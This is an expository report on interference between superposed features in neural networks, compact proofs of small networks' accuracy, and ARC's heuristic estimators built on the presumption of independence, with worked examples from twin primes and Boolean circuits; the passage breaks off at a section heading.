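# Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence in place of proofs about interference in neural networks

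## What is interference, and what would an auditor want to know about it?

Heuristic arguments are a proposed substitute for mathematical proofs about neural networks. A proof about a network has to account for every way in which the network's parts might affect one another. A heuristic argument is an estimate made by presuming that parts with no known connection are statistically independent, and it is accepted until someone points out a connection that it missed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, is the main developer of the idea. The idea is appealing largely because of interference, a kind of disturbance inside networks that is small in each instance but so widespread that it is hard to handle in a proof.

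A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. A typical layer multiplies the old numbers by learned weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear function. In this literature that function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A list of 1,000 activations is a vector, or a point in 1,000-dimensional space, and most of what follows is geometry in that space.

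### Features, and why they share dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for instance that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in activation space. Part of their evidence is an old observation about the vectors that stand for words in language models: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". If feature 1 has direction w₁ and is present with strength x₁, feature 2 has direction w₂ and strength x₂, and so on, the activation vector is the weighted sum

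h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

The picture is an idealisation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes quantities that networks represent along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. Nobody yet knows how common these are. Researchers also have to estimate a trained network's feature directions, whereas the arithmetic below assumes they are known.

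A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. Language models appear to need far more, since a layer has thousands of dimensions but a model seems to have learned millions of concepts (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). Superposition gets around this limit by using directions that are almost perpendicular. For any fixed tolerance, the number of these directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

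Sharing dimensions is worthwhile because features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is present (value 1) with probability p, independently of the other, and the network stores the difference x₁ − x₂. A positive number indicates the first feature and a negative number the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the difference is then zero and both look absent. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error, added over the two features, is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always reporting the second as absent gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

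Training can find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

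### The interference formula

The natural way to read feature i out of the activations is to take the dot product of h with the direction wᵢ. Substituting the weighted sum for h gives

wᵢ · h = xᵢ(wᵢ · wᵢ) + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ), with the sum running over all j other than i.

If every direction has length 1, then wᵢ · wᵢ = 1 and the first term is just xᵢ. The dot product wᵢ · wⱼ of two different directions is their overlap: 0 if they are perpendicular, close to 1 if they nearly coincide, negative if they point away from each other. So

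reading of i = value of i + Σ (overlap of i and j) × (value of j).

Inactive features have value zero and drop out. The remaining sum, over the other features that are active on this input, is the interference. (Some researchers also speak of interference between a network's weights, which is related but separate.) The simpler formula is enough here, though Shi and colleagues use a slightly more general one, in which the direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction for storing it, and a residual term covers any activity not explained by the features.

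Levine illustrates the effect with the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, so when two neighbours are active at strength 1, each reads as 1.31, which is harmless. If the two active features are not neighbours, their directions are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81, so each reads as only 0.19. The inactive feature between them picks up 0.31 from each and reads as 0.62. Anyone who counted features above 0.5 as present would miss both active features and report the inactive one.

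When only one feature is active, it reads as 1 and no other feature reads above 0.31. A network can filter out readings that small with a negative bias followed by a ReLU, which sets every reading below some cutoff to zero but also shrinks the genuine ones. The filter works as long as features are sparse enough that the contributions of the active ones seldom add up to more than the cutoff.

### A running example

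Two dimensions are too few to show interference at scale, so the rest of this report uses an example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Each feature has a direction of length 1, drawn at random. Exactly 10 features are active on any input, each at strength 1, and a feature counts as "on" if its reading is above 0.5.

The overlap between two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If we rotate the space until the first direction lies along the first axis, their dot product is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's 1,000 coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so the square of the first one averages 1/1,000.

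Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random would make the overlaps as a whole only slightly smaller. Shi and colleagues state a classical lower bound on the sum of all the squared overlaps for any set of directions of length 1. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.030, and random directions are about 5% above that minimum. Careful design could still avoid a few unusually large overlaps, or reduce the overlap between features that tend to occur together.

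So each of the 9,990 inactive features receives ten small contributions on every input, some positive and some negative. These usually partly cancel. Occasionally, enough of them may share a sign, or be large enough, to push the reading above 0.5. A later layer will then respond as if the feature were present when it is absent.

An auditor, someone who has to judge whether the network is fit for use, would want to know how often an inactive feature reads as on. We can make this question exact by fixing the 10,000 directions, as the weights of a trained network are fixed, so that only the input is random. We draw the ten active features at random, then pick one of the remaining 9,990 at random. The auditor wants the probability that this feature's overlaps with the ten active ones add up to more than 0.5.

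### What would count as an answer

The most demanding answer is a guarantee for every input that no inactive feature reads above 0.5, whichever ten features are active. An auditor with this guarantee would not need to know which inputs are common, or worry about someone searching for a bad one, but a single exception refutes it. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120° apart. If the features take only positive values and one is active at a time, a ReLU recovers it perfectly. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as for an input with no active features. No method of reading the activations can tell those two inputs apart, even if the first practically never occurs.

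A proved bound on an average tolerates such exceptions as long as they are rare. In the running example it might say that, over the random choice of ten active features, at most one inactive feature in a thousand reads as on. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of this form about small networks. They fix a distribution of inputs and a way of scoring outputs, and prove that the average score is at least some number b. (A floor under the share of correct readings is the same thing as a ceiling on the share of false ones.)

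The most direct proof of this kind runs the network on every possible input and averages the scores. This gives the exact answer, but the number of inputs quickly becomes too large to check. Gross and colleagues studied networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which allows about 16.8 million inputs. They chose four because it was the longest sequence for which they could still check every case. The running example has about 2.7 × 10³³ ways of choosing ten active features, and checking them all at a billion a second would take nearly 10¹⁷ years. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once. Where disturbances have no known pattern, it must allow for the worst way they could combine, which can make the bound too loose to be informative.

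The remaining option is an unproved estimate of the average. A proved upper bound on the rate of false readings can only err by being too high, but an estimate can also be too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the consequences for rare failures in general: an estimate that is too low can lead auditors to miss a real failure, and one that is too high can cause false alarms or send auditing effort to the wrong place.

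Averages, proved or not, also hold only for the specified distribution of inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a study from ARC, Wu and Hilton (2024) stress that inputs that are very rare under one distribution can be much more likely under another, especially when an adversary picks them. For example, people "jailbreak" chatbots by choosing inputs that lead them to give answers their developers tried to prevent.

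### Sampling and rare events

The ordinary way to estimate an average is by sampling, which means drawing n inputs at random from the distribution, running the network on each, and reporting the fraction on which the event occurred. Sampling requires no understanding of the network, and it is hard to improve on for events that happen a few percent of the time.

Random sampling breaks down when an event is much rarer than one in n, because a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no instance of it and the estimate will be zero. Wu and Hilton note that we can't tell from an estimate of zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Suppose a network fails on one input in ten million. A test on a million random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet the network will fail about a hundred times if it handles a billion such inputs. A million runs without a failure show,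 with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

Sampling is easier in the running example than in most cases, because each input yields 9,990 readings of inactive features. This helps in estimating the rate averaged over all features, but an auditor worried about one particular feature gets at most one relevant reading per input.

More computing power lets plain sampling detect rarer events, but some events remain too rare for it to detect. Wu and Hilton studied the probability that a language model's top prediction would be a given word or word fragment, using models of one, two and four layers and cases with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To find the true values, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for every distribution they tested, which was possible because the models were tiny. The estimation methods they tested were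 limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of finding even one instance of an event with probability 10⁻⁷. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu still treated the range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ as out of reach for plain sampling, and added that improbable events can become certain to happen eventually when a model is used at large scale.

An estimate can also be made without sampling. In the running example the directions are known, so one could try to deduce from them how often ten overlaps add up to more than 0.5. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimates of this kind for trained networks. Each is a best guess that assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and it can be revised if more structure turns up. ARC prefers this to proof because a proof has to account for every interaction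 between the parts of a network, including those that are incidental to its behaviour, and ARC regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run.

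## Why do proofs about a network fail on interference?

In the running example, a guarantee covering every input cannot be proved because it is false. Each of the 10,000 features has inputs that make it read as present when it is inactive. An inactive feature has 9,999 overlaps with the other features, typically of size 0.032. Among that many random values, the largest will be about 0.12 and the tenth largest about 0.10, and the ten largest will add up to about 1.06. If the ten features with these overlaps are the active ones, the inactive feature reads 1.06, more than twice the threshold and about what it would read if it were present. The five largest overlaps add up to 0.56, so those five features would be enough to cross the threshold if the overlaps with the other five active features roughly cancelled out.

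A proof that uses less information about the directions gives a worse bound. Suppose it uses only the largest overlap between any two features, which is about 0.18 among about 50 million pairs. Ten active features can then contribute at most 1.8 to the interference. That bound is correct, but no input reaches it, because no feature has ten overlaps of that size.

### Proving an average instead

The auditor's question was about an average, and an average can tolerate a few terrible inputs. For one layer, with the inputs specified as they are here, a proof can in fact answer it quite well. Write S for the sum of a feature's overlaps with the ten active features. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

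probability that S > 0.5 ≤ e^(−0.5t) × (average of e^(t × overlap))¹⁰,

where the average runs over the feature's 9,999 overlaps. With t = 50 the average is about e^1.25, so the bound is e^(12.5 − 25), or about four in a million. Computing all the overlaps takes some 50 billion multiplications, which is a matter of seconds on a modern computer.

This works because the proof uses every overlap individually and the question assumes that the ten active features are drawn at random. In a real network the second condition is the doubtful one, because features of text tend to occur together and the auditor has no list of which ones do.

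If a proof may assume only that ten features are active on each input and that each feature is active on one input in a thousand, it must allow for the possibility that the features with the largest positive overlaps occur together. The highest 14% of a feature's overlaps average just over 0.05, so the features with those overlaps can form groups of ten whose overlaps add up to more than 0.5. If the features in each group always occurred together, the original feature would read as on while inactive for about 14% of inputs. No proof from these weaker assumptions can give a lower figure, since some distribution of inputs that satisfies them has that failure rate. The bound has risen from four in a million to one in seven, although the directions are the same and the bound is still on an average.

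### How bounds grow from layer to layer

The same difficulty arises inside a network even when we know the input distribution perfectly. The second layer receives numbers computed by the first layer rather than a random draw of features, and the errors in those numbers all depend on the same ten active features.

Suppose that the network writes all 10,000 readings, errors included, into a new 1,000-dimensional space along 10,000 new random directions, and reads them out again. The absolute values of each feature's overlaps with the others average about 0.025 and add up to about 250. If a proof uses only the fact that each first-layer reading could be wrong by about 1, it must allow for a second-layer error of about 250. A third layer of the same kind raises the bound above 60,000.

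A better proof would use the fact that no single input makes every first-layer reading wrong by that much. Ten active features produce an activation vector of limited length, which cannot have large readings in every direction at once. This lowers the second-layer bound to about 70, but the error on an ordinary input would be only about 0.3.

Real networks have a ReLU between layers, which can remove small errors before they spread. A proof can rely on this only for inputs where it has already shown that the errors fall below the cutoff.

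### Compact proofs for a network that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in trained networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with only one layer and one attention head. An attention head scores each item in a sequence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted mixture of information from the items. The network represents the 64 possible numbers as directions in 32 dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, although at most four of the numbers are present in any input.

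The researchers worked out how one of these networks does the task and confirmed that the other 150 do it the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers higher scores, and increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. A second route, the direct path, carries the last number in the sequence straight to the output and has little effect. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs.

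To turn this description into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. They tried 102 strategies. The shorter proofs use more of the description and assume the values that would lower accuracy most for anything it leaves unspecified.

The "cubic" proof reduces sequences of four numbers to simpler ones and checks those. Each simpler sequence contains the largest number, the last number and at most one other distinct number. If the network handles all the simpler sequences that can be built from a given sequence's numbers, it provably handles the original sequence too. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs. In each case, the proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

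Checking every combination of three numbers would take too much computation for the "sub-cubic" proofs. Instead, for each pair of largest number and last number, these proofs group all sufficiently small third numbers and assume the worst one. They also bound the direct path separately from the copying, again assuming the worst case. The results below are averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
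|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, each term at its separate worst | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is a great success: it costs about four million times less than checking every input and loses under five percentage points. Below it the bounds fall quickly. (The last few proofs cost about the same on a network this small; their advantage is that the cost would grow more slowly with the size of the network.)

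The fall from 70.2% to 34.9% occurs because the proof takes the worst value of each term in a calculation separately, even when the terms depend on the same number. Suppose that two terms both depend on y, and that one is harmful when y is large and the other when y is small. The proof then treats y as both large and small at once, so it counts a loss that no input can produce. Gross and colleagues reversed much of the fall by moving the average effect of y from one term into the other before taking the worst case.

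Worst cases matter even though these are all bounds on average accuracy, because the proofs average over groups of inputs and assume the worst case within each group. A group counts as correct only if the network would still be right when every unexplained term took its most damaging value. Otherwise the whole group counts as wrong, including the inputs the network gets right. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs in the groups that pass.

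### Structureless errors

Gross and colleagues could not bound the copying step efficiently without multiplying out its matrices. For the attention scores, they found bounds that take less computation, and the errors these bounds must cover have a lot in common with interference. The scores come from a product of four weight matrices, and they depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. In a standard decomposition of the product, the main component is about 620 times stronger than the next. When the researchers removed the leading components from the four matrices, the remainders looked like noise. The proof has to bound how far the product of these four remainders could raise the score of one number relative to another.

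For the network examined most closely, the true answer is 1.85, which is harmless because going up by one raises the score by about 7 on the same scale. But finding the true answer requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the work a shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

The best of the methods that need less computation gave a bound of 5.67. Measuring the most that each matrix can stretch any vector, and multiplying the four results, gave about 43. A method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights gave 97. The crudest method measured the size of each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and gave 2,732, nearly 1,500 times the true value. With a bound of 43, a proof can establish the order of two scores only when the numbers are at least about seven apart. A bound of 2,732 is larger than the difference between the scores of 0 and 63,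 which is about 440, so a proof that uses it can't rule out the network attending to any number.

A proof that multiplies the four stretching factors allows for the case where the direction the first matrix stretches most is also the one the second stretches most, and so on through the fourth. Nothing suggests that the matrices line up this way, but we have no short argument that they don't. In the running example, the equivalent would be ten active features that all overlap strongly and positively with the same inactive one.

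Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless errors, and say that the way they compound is a key obstacle to short proofs. They suspect that there is often no short reason a human could understand for why the errors don't build up. To get around this, they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical cases. ARC funded the project, so this suggestion is not independent support for ARC's programme, but the measurements don't depend on it.

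The networks in this study have one layer and no ReLU neurons. Larger networks multiply many more matrices, with nonlinear functions in between, and there is little reason to expect the gap between 1.85 and the bounds that take little compute to shrink.

### Why the absence of a pattern is hard to prove

ARC reads these results as evidence that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof must bound the error from every incidental interaction. Suppose one neuron in an image model detects curves and passes its result to a later curve detector. A proof about the later neuron based on that connection alone would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal. A researcher would normally assume no such neuron exists unless someone had found one.

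The underlying, more general problem is that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. ARC's main example is the decimal expansion of π. Its digits look random, and mathematicians expect a tenth of them to be zeros in the long run, but nobody has proved it. A proof would have to exclude every hidden regularity that might favour some digits over others, which mathematicians consider out of reach. The Collatz conjecture and the behaviour of certain cryptographic hash functions are similar cases. Each has an easy informal explanation that treats something as random, but no proof.

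Informally, interference usually stays small because the overlaps have no particular relation to each other or to which features are active, so they tend to cancel. A proof for a given network must rule out every relation that would prevent this cancelling.

The comparison with π is imperfect. The claim about π concerns infinitely many digits, so counting can't settle it, whereas a network has finitely many weights and, in practice, finitely many inputs. Any true claim about the network's average behaviour can therefore be proved, if only by checking every case. ARC needs the weaker claim that, for large networks, there is usually no proof short enough to carry out. That is also a conjecture, based on evidence that bounds loosened quickly as proofs got shorter in the networks people have tried. ARC also notes that its heuristic estimate for the max-of-four network is much closer to the true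 accuracy than the proven bounds are.

### Tighter bounds from more structure

One objection to ARC's reading is that an error may look structureless only because nobody has found its structure yet. A better explanation of the network might reveal structure that a proof can use. Two studies from 2024, both of which Jason Gross worked on, show this happening.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that add two numbers on a clock face with 59 positions. Each network has a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Earlier researchers could say what this layer computed, but not how, short of trying every input. The paper found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle, with a width fixed by its weights and a height that depends on the input, and together the rectangles roughly fill the area under a curve. The exact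 area is largest when the proposed answer is the correct sum, so the network favours that answer.

This explanation makes a short proof possible. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the error within a rectangle is at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding this up over the neurons gives a bound that holds for every input, and computing it takes one pass through the neurons instead of a run on every input. For the main network, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70. Any bound below 1 is informative, but the true error was only 0.03 to 0.05.

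The gap arises because the proof adds up errors that partly cancel. Where the rectangles cover too much of the area in one place and too little next to it, the two errors partly offset each other, but Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. The explanation generalised fairly well, since 100 of 151 networks had the expected pattern in every neuron. The approximation was accurate in most of those 100, and for those the typical bound was 0.40, about half the naive bound.

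In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. According to an earlier explanation, each neuron responds in the same way to whole families of rearrangements, which is true but leaves many details of the weights open. When Wu and colleagues built a proof on this explanation and assumed the worst about those details, the accuracy they could prove was 0% for every network.

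They then found that the weights come from small sets of vectors, and that applying a rearrangement only shuffles the vectors within a set. A network that followed this pattern perfectly would treat all 14,400 inputs in essentially the same way, so one run would be enough to check it. The proof checks this idealised network, bounds the distance between it and the real one, and counts an input as correct if the idealised network's margin is larger than that distance.

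Proved accuracy averaged 50.4% across all 100 networks and 91.7% across the 55% in which the researchers saw no departure from the pattern. The proof took 0.75 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for checking every input. Most of the other networks got a bound of about zero. Inspection showed that many of these broke the pattern in specific ways, so the failed proofs had helped the researchers find things they did not yet understand. But Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into a poor bound, since the assumptions in the proof may have been needlessly harsh.

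This partly answers ARC. Errors that made one proof useless disappeared once someone had a better explanation, so no one can tell just by looking at the unexplained part of a network that it has no structure. But both tasks have an exact algebraic solution that the networks had largely learned, and the part left unexplained was small. Neither proof involved thousands of unrelated disturbances, and in the one place where Yip and colleagues had to deal with errors that partly cancelled, they too assumed the worst case.

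### Proofs for models with superposition

More recently, researchers have treated compact proofs largely as a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares standards for judging accounts of how networks work, describes the method, in which a program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The tighter the bound and the less computation it takes, the better the explanation. A bound well below the true accuracy can still rank one explanation above another, but it is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know how often the network fails.

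*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes the approach towards models with many features and proposes deriving the proof from the features of a sparse crosscoder. A sparse crosscoder re-describes a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list, with one list serving several layers. The paper presents crosscoders as better suited to this than sparse autoencoders, an older tool that learns a separate list for each layer. A shared list should make it easier to follow a feature through the network. But it does not make the features perpendicular, so a proof would still need to bound their effects on one another. With 10,000 features there are 50 million pairs to consider, in addition to the combined effects of larger groups.

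None of the bounds from Gross, Yip, Wu and their colleagues covers interference on this scale. Proofs on this scale do exist for networks whose directions are assumed to be random. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider m features with random directions in d dimensions, where k of the features, chosen at random, are active. This is essentially the running example. They add one output for each pair of features, which should be on when both features are active. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million outputs, all computed from the same 1,000 numbers.

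The number of dimensions the network needs for errors to vanish as k and m grow depends on what "vanish" means. Suppose that k grows more slowly than any power of m, and that each output's cutoff is halfway between the score it should get with one active feature and the score it should get with two. For the expected number of wrong outputs to go to zero, the network needs about 16k log m dimensions. For the probability that all outputs are correct to approach 1, it needs only half as many. These requirements differ because outputs share readings. One extremely high reading can make many outputs wrong at once, so a few bad draws can keep the average number of errors high even though almost every draw has none. An auditor who looked only at that average would miss this clustering.

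Li and colleagues can handle so many interference terms because they assume the directions are random. Their probabilities are over the choice of both directions and input. A trained network has one fixed set of directions, which training selected for its effect on performance, so applying the theorem would require showing that these directions behave like a random draw, which is again a claim about a lack of structure. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the many mathematical constructions that compute with superposed features. They argue that a guarantee for the construction is no evidence that training found the same mechanism, and that only the trained weights and their effects can show whether it did.

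## What is the presumption of independence?

Nobody can prove that a trained network's feature directions behave like a random draw, but it is still possible to estimate what would follow if they did. The presumption of independence is a rule for making such estimates. If X and Y are two quantities and we know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

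E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Here E[X] is the average, or expected value, of X. The equation holds for independent quantities but often fails for others. The difference between its two sides is the covariance of X and Y, so using the rule means guessing that the covariance is zero. When X and Y each equal 1 if a particular event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the rule estimates the probability of both events as the product of their separate probabilities.

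Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, treat the equation as a default. An estimate that relies on it is defeasible, meaning it can be revised if someone points out a relation between X and Y. They think anyone who has to guess will almost inevitably use some such rule, because without information there is no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one. They don't claim to have invented the rule, which mathematicians have long used and Terence Tao stated in nearly the same form in 2012.

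### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many pairs but have no proof. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of the number of pairs up to any given number.

A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 such pairs.

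But the two events are related. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number picked blindly. Division by 3 has the opposite effect. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 only half the time, where an unrelated number would avoid it two times in three. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for division by 5 and 35/36 for division by 7, and the factors get closer to 1 as the primes get larger. Altogether,

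2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32

and the estimate rises to about 8,250. The true number of pairs below a million is 8,169.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways the corrected estimate could still be wrong. One is chance. Their rough calculation predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and they say that none or several would be no great surprise. The actual number is four. The other possible source of error is a relation that nobody has noticed. For primes that differ by one, the first calculation would also predict 6,250 pairs below a million and infinitely many in total. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

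In both cases, the presumption of independence gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs, but in one of them there are only finitely many. The probabilities from a heuristic argument measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a relation.

### A circuit with a shared input

A Boolean circuit is a fixed sequence of operations on values that are 0 or 1. Take one with three inputs, each of them 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others:

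(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

Each inner AND is 1 with probability 1/4. If we presume they are independent, the output is 1 with probability 1/16. But both use x₂, so the output is 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1, which has probability 1/8. The default estimate is therefore half the true value.

We can repair the estimate by splitting the calculation according to x₂. When x₂ is 0, the output is 0. When x₂ is 1, the inner ANDs reduce to x₁ and x₃, which share no inputs, so the rule gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Averaging the two cases gives 1/8. Tao has a second rule for this situation, which is to treat two events as independent once we have accounted for their known connection, if we suspect no other. The repaired estimate therefore still presumes independence, but only after the split on x₂.

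In this circuit the default estimate is too low. Christiano and colleagues work through another three-input circuit, whose last step checks whether two intermediate values differ. Those two values also share an input, but here the default estimate is too high, at 30/64 when the true probability is 2/8.

### How large a revision can be

Fermat's last theorem, now proved, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. A heuristic argument takes b to be no larger than a, so the sum lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. For n = 3, this range contains a³ numbers, of which a have the form a³ + b³ and about 0.26a are perfect cubes. If these two properties are unrelated, the expected number of matches is a × 0.26a / a³, or 0.26/a. The sum of this over all values of a grows without limit, though very slowly. The argument therefore predicts that solutions exist for n = 3,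 about one with a and b up to 100 and about three up to a million. For n = 4, the corresponding sum is finite, and the estimated probability of any solution is 2.8%.

Christiano and colleagues then revise the second figure step by step. Checking a = 6 by hand and finding no solution lowers it to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so solutions for different values of a are not independent, and allowing for this lowers the figure to 1.4%. Accounting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%, and accounting for the fact that fourth powers leave only certain remainders when divided by 5 raises it to 2.2%. None of these corrections changes the conclusion that a solution is unlikely.

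For n = 3, a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. There are no small solutions, so there are none at all. This single observation lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

Christiano and colleagues consider this case unusual, and a good example supports them. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. The heuristic count predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481. Still, nothing in the calculation for cubes distinguished it in advance from the calculation that correctly predicted solutions to Euler's equation.

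### From a rule to an algorithm

In all these examples, a person decided which relations mattered and how to correct for them. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, to decide how to make the corrections. It takes a precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments Π, and returns a number, written G(X | Π). People or other programs have to find the arguments.

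A heuristic estimator is modeled on a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". The proof checker returns "don't know" until it receives a valid proof, and one valid proof is enough to settle the statement. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments, and further arguments can always change that number. It therefore has to combine arguments that push the estimate in different directions.

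Combining heuristic arguments can be difficult. Christiano and colleagues give the example of estimating the total weight of all round trips through a network of weighted links. One argument looks at the links leaving each point and another at the links entering it, and the two can give estimates with opposite signs. When all the weights are positive, presuming that the two arguments are independent suggests a simple way to merge them. The merged estimate was more accurate than either original on many networks, but on some it was worse than using no argument at all. This was because they had missed that picking the same link twice violates the conditions behind both arguments at once.

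They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- If X is a constant c, the estimate is c. An estimator that failed this could hardly count as estimating an average.
- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π). True averages always obey this, so estimates that violate it contradict one another.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments are present. This makes heuristic arguments at least as expressive as proofs.
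- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating arguments or changing their order leaves it unchanged too, so nobody can gain by insisting.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six, and they say that all six might not be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

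The main open problem Christiano and colleagues pose is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing without accepting spurious ones. They make this testable by collecting estimates that experts would be astonished to see revised significantly, such as the number of twin primes below some large limit. For each example, there should be a formal version of the argument that leads the estimator to the accepted estimate, even after an opponent adds any misleading arguments they like. They planned to keep some examples private because an estimator could pass by having the expected answers built in.

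### Why the known candidates fail

A simple estimator uses only proven upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest two. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1 but are too complicated for anyone to prove anything more about them. The product AB is provably between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. But exactly one of the four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, while their estimates add up to 2, which means the estimator is not linear. It also does not presume that A and B are independent, which would have given an estimate of 1/4 for each product.

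The best candidate in the 2022 paper is cumulant propagation, which follows chosen correlations through a calculation and sets all the others to zero. It has every property on the list except respect for proofs, and a small example is enough to show the failure. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that someone has pointed out that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has mentioned X and Z. The method takes the missing covariance to be zero, so

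E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. The error comes from treating X and Z as unrelated when both closely follow Y. A better default for X and Z is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the answer 0.42.

Computing the covariance of every pair of variables avoids the problem and takes a moderate amount of computation. For relations among larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential increase in computation. They also reject replacing negative estimates with zero, because this discards everything that went into the estimate and, in its simple form, breaks linearity.

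### How an estimator differs from a Bayesian prior

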